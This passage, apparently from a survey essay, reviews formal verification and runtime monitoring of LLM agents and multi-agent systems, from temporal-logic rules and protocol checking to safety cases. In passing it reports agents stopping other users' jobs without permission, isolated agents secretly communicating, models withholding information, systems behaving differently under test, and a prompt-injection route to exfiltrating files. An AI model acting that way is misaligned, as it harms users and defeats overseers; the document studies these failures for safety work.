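where `F` means "eventually", like ◇. Xavier and colleagues present this as a rule that deployments need approval, but it puts the approval after the deployment. In their implementation, the rule fails only if a second deployment happens before any approval. A workflow that deploys once and never asks anyone passes. None of the tool's seven forms of rule directly expresses "no deployment until approval", although the path check can cover it.

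### Checking recorded runs with AgentVerify

*AgentVerify* provides 23 templates in temporal logic, covering memory, tools, outside services and people. One requires approval before any high-risk tool call. Another requires a person to confirm a critical action within a set number of steps after the action, which is too late if it is irreversible. A template that forbids deceptive answers works only if some other component can detect deception.

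The templates can also forbid actions that users want. One prohibits sending an email after deleting a file, but in the paper's example of a violation, the user asked the agent to delete a temporary file and then email a summary to a manager.

The main experiment in AgentVerify checks recorded runs, although the paper calls AgentVerify a model checking framework. The experiment ran an agent based on GPT-4-turbo, a model far behind those of 2026, through 15 artificial scenarios and compared several methods of detecting violations. Checking the full record after each run was 86.7% accurate, while a much simpler method, which checks conditions before and after each action, was 80% accurate. The difference is equivalent to one scenario in 15 and is not statistically significant.

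AgentVerify's runtime monitor was only 6.7% accurate. It missed every catastrophic failure because these failures developed over more steps than it could track. The check after the run caught them all, which is useful for an audit but too late to stop an irreversible action.

### Repairing protocols with TraceFix

The gate assistant does one thing at a time. LLM agents that run at the same time and share files can block one another, just as robots can. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, use model checking to design protocols for them:

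1. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads a description of the task. It lists the agents, the message channels between them, and the shared resources, most of which only one agent may use at a time.
2. It writes each agent's part of the protocol in PlusCal, a language that looks like ordinary pseudocode. Where an agent has a choice, such as approving a draft or asking for changes, the protocol includes both options.
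3. A model checker called TLC explores every choice and every order of events, up to a limit on the number of waiting messages. It looks for deadlocks, for two agents holding the same lock, and for locks or messages left over at the end.
4. If TLC finds a counterexample, the language model uses it to revise the protocol, and TLC checks the new version.

In one task, four researchers write a survey paper with a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor. The first protocol let the analyst stop after answering each researcher's initial request. TLC found a 97-step run in which the reviewer asked for a revision and a researcher needed new figures, but the analyst had already stopped. The researcher then waited for the analyst, the reviewer for the researcher, and the editor for the reviewer. After two repairs to the protocol, TLC explored 7.7 million states and found no violation.

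All 48 tasks passed, 30 on the first attempt and the other 18 after one to four repairs. Only 4 of the 16 hardest tasks passed on the first attempt. Deadlocks caused 20 of the 29 failed checks. Protocols with messages and retries often needed repairs, while tasks that involved only locks never did.

The software puts each agent's part of the verified protocol into that agent's prompt. A monitor rejects any message or lock request that the task's list of channels and resources does not allow, but it does not enforce the order of steps. An agent can therefore take two permitted locks in the wrong order and cause a deadlock that TLC had ruled out.

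Xia and colleagues compared four ways of running the tasks in simulation, with 432 runs of each using GPT-5 mini. In a livelock, the agents keep acting but make no progress.

| Arrangement | Runs that met every objective | Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol in prompts, with the monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Verified protocol in prompts, without the monitor | 69.7% | 21.1% |
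| A mediator handles all locks and messages | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Group chat, with no protocol or locks | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The mediator had the fewest deadlocks but could not adapt when a tool failed, so more than half of its runs left something unfinished. With a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, average completion fell by about 15 percentage points under the monitor or the mediator, and by 30 to 36 points under the other two arrangements.

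The chat agents in the table also had no locks to use, so the table does not isolate the effect of verification, but a paired experiment on 15 tasks does. With the monitor on throughout, verification roughly halved the share of runs that got stuck, from 31.1% when the protocol had failed TLC's check to 14.1% when it had passed. Xia and colleagues deliberately left liveness out of TLC's checks, because a reviewer may legitimately keep rejecting a draft, so livelock went unchecked. They attribute the deadlocks that remained in their main experiment to agents that departed from the verified order.

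A protocol can also pass because it has been made simpler than the task. When TLC ran out of time, the language model cut retries or the researchers allowed fewer waiting messages. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that simplifying a protocol can remove behaviour the task needs. When they rechecked five of the hardest tasks, one timed out after five minutes even at the default limit of three messages per channel, so the original proof for that task presumably covers a smaller model.

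### From English sentences to formal rules

An operator usually starts with a sentence in ordinary language, which someone has to translate into a formula. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) calls this translation the bottleneck of the whole field. It cites the Planetarium benchmark, which tests whether language models can turn descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal planning language. GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best fine-tuned model got the meaning right in 34.2% of its translations.

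These figures come from older models, including GPT-4o from 2024, and a narrow test. *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out that Planetarium covers only three classical planning domains.

*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) compares model generations more directly. GPT-4o and GPT-5 each translated plans into state machines and goals into temporal logic, and a model checker then decided whether each plan was valid. The F1 score, which penalises both rejecting valid plans and accepting invalid ones, was 51.5% for GPT-4o and 96.3% for GPT-5, excluding cases where the checker could not read the translation (35% for GPT-4o and 7% for GPT-5). But GPT-5 scored 99.65% when it judged the plans itself, so on this test the formal check made its verdicts less accurate. Ramani and colleagues also found translations that passed the check without fully capturing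 the plan.

More recent tests had mixed results. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), current models translated most requirements correctly within a few attempts, with only a few examples in the prompt. They kept making errors on some requirements. For example, when a requirement stated that only the person who started a call may talk and that everyone else may only listen, their formulas often covered just one of the two conditions. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that success falls as formulas get larger and their temporal operators are more deeply nested.

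Systems specialised for translating natural language into temporal logic still often get the meaning wrong. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes one that produced well-formed formulas 93.7% of the time, but only 27.8% of its formulas had the right meaning. It did better than GPT-4o and the other older models tested, but the comparison did not include the leading models of 2026. For companies that need to run a small model on their own computers, *LTLGuard* (2026) raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B from 7.1% to 40% by forcing it to follow the grammar of temporal logic and showing it relevant examples.

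Even when a language model scores well on a benchmark, its translation of a new requirement is hard to check because there is no reference formula to compare it with. A correct answer among five attempts helps only someone who can tell which attempt is correct. Researchers have a similar difficulty when marking translations. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), which covers translation into ATL, uses another language model to judge formulas that do not exactly match the reference, partly because a correct translation may use different names for the same agents and facts.

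People also make mistakes when translating rules into formulas. They could easily write "A person must approve each reset" as □(reset → ◇approve), which allows the approval to arrive a week after the reset. Agentproof's deployment rule and AgentVerify's confirmation template have the same flaw. An engineer could catch it by writing out a few short runs, including one in which the reset comes first, asking the operator which runs break the rule, and checking whether the formula rejects the same ones.

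### Checking before or during a run

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for LLM agents. They describe a trade-off between checking before a run and checking during it. A check beforehand can cover every path and reject a plan before it does any harm, but it needs a finite workflow, and most deployed agents choose their actions during the run. A check during the run works for such agents because it evaluates each action as it comes up, but it cannot account for actions the language model has not yet chosen.

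Some properties of agents that plan as they go can be proved before the run. Dantas and colleagues go too far in describing checking beforehand as inapplicable to these agents, for which they recommend monitoring during the run. The gate assistant is one such agent, and the proof about approvals covers every plan that its code permits. An engineer cannot check an individual plan in advance because it does not exist yet. It therefore makes sense to combine the two methods by proving that the enforcement code is correct and then running it as a monitor. VeriGuard, a Google system in the survey, similarly verifies a policy in advance and then uses it to filter the agent's actions.

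An agent can still fail its tasks when a monitor blocks its unsafe actions. In one study that Dantas and colleagues cite, a monitor stopped as many as 94% of the unsafe actions by two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, yet in most settings the agents finished under 5% of their tasks both correctly and safely. The outcome may depend on what the monitor does after it finds a problem. Agent-C, another system in their survey, guides the language model to a permitted action instead of just blocking the forbidden one. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task score rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

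Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence for nine main claims with GRADE, a system from medical research. Seven received the lowest rating, "very low", meaning the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. These include the result about blocked actions and the claim that Agentproof finds structural defects in under a second. Each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow settings. The other two claims received a "moderate" rating, but neither is evidence that verification makes agents safe. One is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a safety benchmark from 2024, and the other is that language models write temporal logic with correct syntax over 90% of the time.

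Even these ratings may be too high, because Dantas and colleagues started each claim at "high", whereas GRADE starts observational studies at "low". A single reviewer also chose the 38 studies. When three of the authors later checked the selection, they found 11 relevant papers that the review did not include, ten of which were available at the time of the original search.

The survey identifies only two studies of multi-agent verification, AgentVerify and one on assigning tasks to manufacturing robots. Both represent the whole system as a single state machine, and neither uses ATL or any other method for determining what the agents could achieve together or against one another.

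## Whether safe agents make a safe society

Two robots that each follow the rule "enter only if the corridor looks empty" can collide without breaking it if they both look at the same moment and then go in, as the earlier model checking showed. An inspector who tested each robot alone would pass both, because neither would meet another robot.

A system can be unsafe even if every agent in it meets its specification. Proving the system safe also requires showing that the specifications together rule out the unsafe outcome, and here neither rule covers simultaneous entry. Searching the robots' joint states exposes the problem, but the number of joint states multiplies with every robot added. Since the early 1980s, computer scientists have therefore looked for ways to check one agent at a time and combine the results.

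### Assume-guarantee reasoning

An engineer can rarely prove anything useful about a robot without assuming something about its surroundings, which include the other robots. Assume-guarantee reasoning states these assumptions openly and then proves them about the agents they concern. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) uses the notation

⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩

to mean that any system which contains the component M and satisfies A also satisfies P. The simplest rule for two components is:

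If ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩.

Here "true" means no assumption, and M₁ ∥ M₂ means the two components running together. For example, suppose the robots share an accurate clock and A is "robot 2 is inside only during odd-numbered minutes". Robot 1 enters only in even-numbered minutes and leaves before the minute ends, so if A is true, the robots are never inside together. A separate check of robot 2's program establishes A. Each check involves one robot and one short statement about the other.

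In this rule robot 1 relies on robot 2, but robot 2 relies on nobody. Agents often rely on each other, which suggests a circular version. Write G₁ for robot 1's guarantee and G₂ for robot 2's:

If robot 1 satisfies G₂ → G₁ and robot 2 satisfies G₁ → G₂, then together they satisfy G₁ ∧ G₂.

Abadi and Plotkin's *A Logical View of Composition* points out that this reasoning is not sound in general, and the colliding robots are a counterexample. Let G₁ mean that robot 1 never enters while robot 2 is inside or entering, and let G₂ be the same with the robots swapped. If robot 2 always keeps G₂, then robot 1 always keeps G₁, because robot 1 can see a robot that is already inside, and G₂ rules out simultaneous entry. The same argument works for robot 2. Both implications hold, yet the robots can enter together and break both guarantees in the same step.

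*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) uses a stricter condition, which requires an agent's guarantee to stay true for at least one step longer than its assumption. The colliding robots do not meet this condition because G₁ and G₂ become false together, so the false proof no longer works.

Robots that take turns in the corridor would pass. Suppose robot 1 goes first, and each robot ends its turn by leaving the corridor and sending "your turn". Each robot guarantees never to send this message falsely, provided that it has received no false one. The first false message would have to come from a robot that had received only true ones, which its guarantee rules out, so no false message is ever sent. Abadi and Plotkin turn this argument into a general proof by induction on the length of the run.

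The argument works for safety properties but not for liveness properties, because it depends on there being a first moment at which something goes wrong. Suppose each of two robots guarantees that it will eventually cross if the other eventually crosses. If each waits for the other to go first, both satisfy this guarantee, but neither ever crosses. In Abadi and Lamport's example, two programs endlessly copy each other's variable. If both variables start at 0, circular reasoning correctly shows that they stay at 0, but it would also lead to the false conclusion that both eventually equal 1.

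Splitting a proof into parts is not always worth it. Lamport's *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder* discusses when it is. The main gain is that an automatic tool may be able to check each part when the whole system is too large for it.

### What the proof takes for granted

Each guarantee must restrict only what its own agent does, so the engineer has to know which agent can change what. In Abadi and Plotkin's example, only the first process can write to one variable and only the second can write to the other. Without this condition, an engineer could use "the robots are never both inside" as both G₁ and G₂. Each robot would then only have to satisfy "if P, then P", which is true of any program, and the rule would prove any safety property. In the warehouse, the condition fails if a maintenance app can also send "your turn" in robot 1's name.

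The model must also include every channel between the agents. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another. Any proof that treated those agents as independent would therefore rest on a false premise.

Finally, someone has to come up with the assumptions about the other agents, and those assumptions must be true. *STV+AGR* (2022), which presents a tool for applying the method to questions about strategic ability, reports that the main difficulty is defining the right assumptions. With language models, even a mild assumption can fail, such as that an agent told to maximise the group's revenue will share information when it loses nothing by doing so. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* reports that several capable models withheld information under these conditions. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible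 group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50% with the same instructions. Both models are old by now, but the result is a reason not to infer cooperation from ability.

An engineer can enforce an assumption instead of trusting it. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each learned agent a shield, which removes from its options any action that would break the agent's obligations. Each shield may rely on the other agents meeting their obligations, which makes the reasoning circular, and the obligations are all safety properties. Dantas and colleagues found no general method of this kind for LLM agents in arbitrary arrangements.

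### Missing specifications and failed proofs

When a proof about a whole system fails, the engineer needs to know whether to change the specifications, the agents or the proof. One way to find out is to replace each agent with an imaginary one that may do anything its specification permits. If the imaginary robots can collide, as they can under the rule "enter only if the corridor looks empty", a specification is missing, and building the real robots more carefully to the same specification will not help.

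If the imaginary robots cannot collide but the real ones do, either a robot has broken its specification or an assumption about the surroundings is false. A proof can also fail when the system is safe, because the proof rule is too weak. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000) shows that several sound circular rules have this weakness and gives a new rule without it.

Two recent papers present the missing specification as a theorem about AI. In *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026), a forbidden goal requires two capabilities at once, and each of two agents has only one of them. For example, one warehouse assistant might know the code for resetting the corridor gates but be unable to send commands, while another can send commands but does not know the code. Neither can reset the gates alone, but together they can. The paper concludes that validating components separately can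 give no formal guarantee about the whole, however carefully engineers design them. That conclusion is too strong, because the result shows only that agents may be able to do together what neither can do alone. If the first assistant's specification also forbids it to reveal the code, and a proof shows that it complies, then validating the assistants separately does guarantee that they cannot combine to reset the gates.

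*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows that any certificate for single agents must either approve some unsafe pairs or reject some safe ones. It constructs two families of agents, α₁, α₂, … and β₁, β₂, …, all safe alone, such that αᵢ and βⱼ are unsafe together exactly when i = j. Suppose a certifier wanted a list of approved agents such that two agents are safe together exactly when both are on it. Since α₁ is safe with β₂, and α₂ with β₁, all four must be on the list. But α₁ and β₁ are unsafe together, so no such list can exist. A cautious certifier can still use a list that rejects some safe pairs.

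Software engineers knew long before LLM agents that parts which work correctly alone can fail when combined. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) traces the study of this problem to older research on "feature interaction" and "architectural mismatch".

### A test for emergence

People often call such failures emergent. A group's property is emergent relative to a list of facts about each agent, such as its scores when tested alone, if two groups can match on every listed fact and still differ in the property. This definition is more useful than calling a property emergent whenever a group has it and its members lack it, which is true of almost everything a group does, including forming a queue. To test for emergence, a researcher keeps the listed facts fixed, changes only how the agents are connected or what they share, and measures the property again.

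*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) comes close to this design. Nine agents each choose between service A, which can complete six jobs, and service B, which can complete two. Suppose every agent chooses A 70% of the time. If they choose independently, the group completes about 7.4 jobs on average. If all nine base their choice on the same random number, they all choose the same service, and the average is 4.8 (0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2). Each agent chooses A at the same rate in both groups, so the difference doesn't show in any single agent's choices.

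The researchers gave the agents in a group either the same number or different ones. In two of the four models tested, agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions, but the groups completed markedly different numbers of jobs. The number of completed jobs was therefore emergent relative to those rates, though it would not be emergent relative to a description that also included the numbers the agents received and how each agent responded to them. Likewise, the corridor collision is emergent relative to tests of each robot alone, but a model checker can derive it from the two programs. Emergent failures can still be analyzed, but only by measuring or specifying more of the system than before.

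### The case for many limited agents

Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* that developers should build large systems from many agents with deliberately limited abilities, permissions and resources. Part of their case is that labour can be divided among the agents. An assistant that can read private files, browse untrusted websites and send messages to anyone is dangerous, because an instruction planted on a web page could make it send the files to a stranger. If different agents hold these permissions, no single agent can do this.

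Failures should also be easier to trace. Engineers can log every message between agents, find the component that failed, and repair it without disturbing the rest. An agent with a narrow contract that lists its inputs, outputs and tools is much easier to verify than a general model with every permission. Hyland and colleagues compare this to aerospace and medicine, where regulators can assess components separately.

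The remaining argument is redundancy, meaning that several agents can catch faults that one would miss. If three agents check a plan and each misses a given fault 10% of the time, all three miss it once in a thousand times, provided their mistakes are independent. If they run on the same model and share its blind spots, all three could miss it as often as one time in ten.

Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that such systems have less general ability for the same computing power, but consider this trade-off acceptable. They also raise several objections, including that an orchestrator with unlimited access would recreate the single powerful agent the design was meant to avoid. They suggest giving orchestrators narrow mandates and having several check one another. Another objection is that interactions between agents could produce behaviour that is harder to predict than a single model's. They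 reply, as *Distributional AGI Safety* does, that people can at least read the messages between agents.

This is a strong argument for limiting permissions, but the claim that assurance becomes a local matter is weaker. Verifying the contracts proves the system safe only if the contracts together imply safety. Three agents that separately have access to files, the web and outgoing messages are as dangerous as one agent with all three permissions if they pass everything to each other. Someone still has to prove that the whole system is safe, and the paper, a position piece and research agenda, gives no general method for doing so.

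### When a team beats one strong agent

Dividing work among agents can also make the results worse. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams, keeping the prompts, tools and computing budget the same. They tested 260 combinations of task, model and arrangement, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The agents in each team either worked independently and pooled their outputs, answered to an orchestrator, debated as equals, or answered to an orchestrator while also having some direct discussion with each other.

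| Task | Worst team, relative to one agent | Best team, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Software repair | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in a Minecraft game | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide because different agents can study filings and news at the same time. With an orchestrator, the average score rose from 35% to 63%. In the Minecraft task, a single agent could craft a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and used up its budget on messages.

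The best predictor of whether adding agents would help was how well one agent did alone. Once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding agents usually did not help. This threshold correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94% of cases on two further benchmarks. Kim and colleagues call it a practical rule, not a universal principle. The models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind the best models of late 2026. Today's models have probably passed the threshold on many tasks where teams once helped, so if the rule still holds, adding agents will usually no longer help on those tasks.

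An earlier version of the study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and teams with an orchestrator 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures caused, not the increase in failed tasks. Teams failed at tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

The experiment weakens the simplest argument from redundancy, because extra agents catch mistakes only if some part of the system compares their answers. The independent teams had several agents on each problem but no such comparison, and they did worst of all at web research and planning. The experiment does not directly test the proposal of Hyland and colleagues, because it measured success rather than safety and used general models rather than deliberately limited ones.

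### Diffusion of responsibility

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of agents makes the same safety choices as one agent running on the same model. In the main task, the agents wrote a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The program could not meet both goals, so the agents had to choose which one to give up.

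In the team, a manager divided the work into eight parts for eight coders, who could not message one another. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. How a model performs alone, or in a team on another task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

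Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which agents that would prevent a harm on their own fail to do so in a group. Another language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it was missing patients, or tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. The table shows each arrangement's average gain over the plain team across models, in points, and how much of that gain remained after statistically adjusting for these behaviours.

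| Arrangement | Gain in safety score | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was one of the coders, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. The document stated the system's safety requirements, and the manager wrote it before dividing the work. It barely changed how often agents tested the program, and seems to have worked by making each coder more cautious. Combining the safety lead with the document was the most reliable remedy on both tasks. Group chat helped some models but not others. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every coder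 to take personal responsibility for the whole system.

The sepsis result is consistent with a missing specification. A coder who finished one module had done what the manager asked, but nobody was assigned to make sure the finished program caught sepsis. Srinivasan and colleagues note that keeping to an assigned task is often sensible, since an agent that exceeds its instructions can also cause harm. The safety lead closes the gap because its specification is the property that the whole system must satisfy.

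The evidence for the remedies is stronger than the evidence for the explanation. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so the arrangements caused the gains, but they only observed the testing and fixing. The model that labelled the transcripts was also given each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, and that result was not statistically significant. Only 45 of that task's 90 test articles were genuine, so any full list of 50 contained at least 10% misinformation and could not meet the 5% target.

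In a third test, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical clients. The gap was clear for Opus 4.1 and smaller for most other models. Adding an independent ethics lead more than closed the gap for Opus 4.1.

### Agents that serve different people

The sepsis coders all worked for the same client, whereas the agents in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) each serve a different user and have to share something scarce. The paper compares a single coordinator serving everyone with a team of separate agents, in 77 scenarios and with up to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate agents produced worse results for the group in all four settings. The table gives the results for Opus 5 in three of them, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

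| Shared resource | One coordinator | Separate agents that can message | What helped the separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget for researchers' jobs | 64% | 30% | A lead told to rank jobs by value, which beat the coordinator with four or eight users but not sixteen |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | A lead, a known order of priority and dropping the last item (97%) |
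| Full calendar at a clinic | 84% | 71% | Firm instructions to book urgent patients the same day (95%) |

On the computing budget, agents that could not message reached only 7%. Larger teams were also more passive. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. A developer who had tested only small teams would have missed this. For some symbolic agents, cutoff theorems settle whether results from small teams hold for larger ones, but these theorems do not cover language models.

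Agents sometimes did better with less communication. In the clinic runs that allowed a direct comparison, where agents could already read shared patient notes, Opus 5 agents did better without private messages (81%) than with them (70%).

Some agents also helped the group at the expense of individual users. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, because the score counted only the total value of finished work. Whether those runs were worse depends on whether the specification protects each user's jobs or only the total value.

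In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a joint meal or trip, and one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did. In the runs where a team completed an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that completed it 94–99% of the time, but that agent had received it in time in only 47–67% of runs. When the researchers reran failed cases with Opus 5, 46% succeeded with no changes, and 73% succeeded when the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Letting only a lead check out made almost no difference (47%).

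Paliskara and colleagues designed the scenarios to create conflict, so the results do not show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. The coordinator also had the advantage of seeing everyone's requests, which real users may not want to allow. When agents belong to strangers or rival companies, they may not all accept the same coordinator or lead. The owner of the booking system could still require every agent to read its messages before paying.

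## From proofs and simulations to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts from a claim, such as "the two robots will never be in the corridor together", and splits it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence a reviewer can inspect, such as a proof, a test record or a maintenance log. It also includes the reasons why the evidence supports the claim. Railway and nuclear regulators have asked for safety cases for decades.

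Proofs can supply only some of the evidence for a safety case. Huang, Peng and Zhao (2022) use formal verification where engineers can model the agents and their environment explicitly. For learned components, they add reliability assessment and safety arguments. The safety case for the corridor needs the same mix of methods, in proportions that vary by robot.

### The corridor case, built twice

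Suppose two BDI robots take turns by sending "your turn", as in the previous section. The operator's main claim is that the robots will never be inside together during the next year. AJPF can prove that each robot enters only when it believes it has the turn, and gives the turn away only when it believes it has left. A model checker can then prove that the robots are never inside together if they follow these rules and their beliefs are true.

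Now suppose that the robots send no messages and each has a neural network that turns a camera image into "enter" or "wait". A verifier might prove local robustness for particular test images, but it can't prove that the network waits whenever the corridor is occupied, because nobody has a formula that defines which images show an occupied corridor. The safety case therefore depends mostly on trials.

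| What the case must show | BDI robots | Neural robots |
|---|---|---|
| Each decision suits its inputs | Proof, from running AJPF on the code | Proof only for small changes to particular images |
| The robots' decisions fit together | Proof, from model checking the turn-taking | No proof: simulation and trials |
| The sensors report the truth | No proof: trials of the exit sensor | No proof: trials of the camera and network together |
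| The model matches the warehouse | No proof: site survey and timing tests | No proof: the same, plus a comparison of test images with real ones |
| The specification is the right one | No proof: review by the people who work there | No proof: the same review |
| The case stays valid after deployment | No proof: a log of changes, and a new AJPF run after each edit | No proof: monitoring, and new trials after each retraining |

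The last four rows contain no proof for either kind of robot, and a problem in any of them could lead to an accident. Robot 1's wheel counter could indicate that the robot has left while its trailer is still inside. The radio could deliver an old "your turn" message a second time, which the model does not account for. The main claim does not mention people, so a robot could hit a worker in the corridor without violating it. The operator might also buy a third robot next spring.

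The neural case becomes much stronger if the engineer takes the critical decision away from the network. Ordinary code could block "enter" unless the robot has the turn, leaving the network to decide only when to use it. Dennis, Farrell and Fisher (2023), in *Developing Multi-Agent Systems with Degrees of Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, recommend choosing the type of agent for each task according to the speed, transparency and accuracy the task needs. In a vehicle, they would usually give recognition to a learned component and high-level decisions to a symbolic agent. Emergency obstacle avoidance may have to be neural because a symbolic agent would react too slowly. They also recommend monitoring each agent during operation to check that it meets its requirements. Their short position paper has no experiments, but the table supports the advice: moving a decision into readable code changes "no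 proof" to "proof" in the second row.

### Three assumptions behind proofs about moving machines

The gaps in the table are not peculiar to corridors. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, identify three assumptions that proofs about software in vehicles and robots usually make. Their example is a car that must not pass a stop sign. The car is at position x with speed v, and the sign is at m. The car can brake at rate b, accelerate at rate A, and make a new decision at least every ε seconds. It may accelerate only if

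2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)

and otherwise it brakes. If it starts with enough room to stop, an engineer can prove that it never passes the sign. Take a car travelling at 10 metres per second, with b = 5, A = 2 and ε = 0.1. It needs 10 metres to stop, and the rule lets it accelerate only if the sign is at least 11.4 metres away.

The proof assumes that the software already has a symbolic description of the world, including the number m. A real car has to find the sign in a camera image. If its vision software places the sign 2 metres too far away, the car may accelerate when the sign is 10.5 metres away, and then it cannot stop in time.

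The proof also assumes that the designer knows what every agent might do in every state. The model need not specify which action an agent will choose, but it must include every action the agent could take. The stop-sign model has no other road users, so it does not cover a car being pushed from behind. A model of two warehouse robots leaves out the worker who props a trolley in the corridor.

The remaining assumption is that the equations of motion are accurate enough. If a wet road halves the braking rate b, the same car needs 20 metres to stop, and the value of b used in the proof is wrong.

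Fulton and colleagues still consider proofs worthwhile. Their system, FOSSIL, locates dangerous objects by comparing an image with stored pictures of them. A monitor then blocks any action that breaks the safety rule, while the network still learns from the whole image. For the other two assumptions, they recommend checking the model's predictions while the system runs and correcting the model when its predictions fail. In exploratory experiments, a version that learned the effects of its own actions found much better safety constraints than the researchers had supplied. But the researchers illustrate the method on *Road Runner*, an Atari game in which a car always looks the same, and acknowledge that FOSSIL does not ensure robust image matching.

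### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious plan for closing these gaps is to put the world itself into the proof. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of high-risk AI provide a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, including what the modellers are unsure about.
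- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, for example that the chance of a collision in a year is below one in a million.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check.

Neural network verification usually relates a network's inputs to its outputs. A world model lets the specification refer to outcomes, such as whether anyone gets hurt. People don't need to understand how the AI system works internally, because the verifier only has to show that the system, or a particular output from it, meets the specification.

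The case for this approach begins with a limit of testing, which can find failures but cannot show that none remain. An attacker may also search harder than the testers did. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months and that users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Other branches of engineering moved beyond relying on testing by developing theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade.

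People can also accept proofs from capable AI systems that they do not trust, because a few hundred lines of code can check a proof, even though finding one can be very hard. Engineers can design systems with verification in mind instead of trying to verify every possible system. They can start with narrow products, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

The main criticism is that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, whose engineers verified that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults but had no proof that the rover would land safely on Mars. Dickson cites one analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the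 risk.

Dickson argues that the most worrying AI threats are much harder to model than a landing. To predict exactly how a new virus affects people, a verifier would need to simulate a human body, which has an estimated 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds also says the required biology is far beyond current science, and he does not consider the approach a competitive replacement for generally capable AI.

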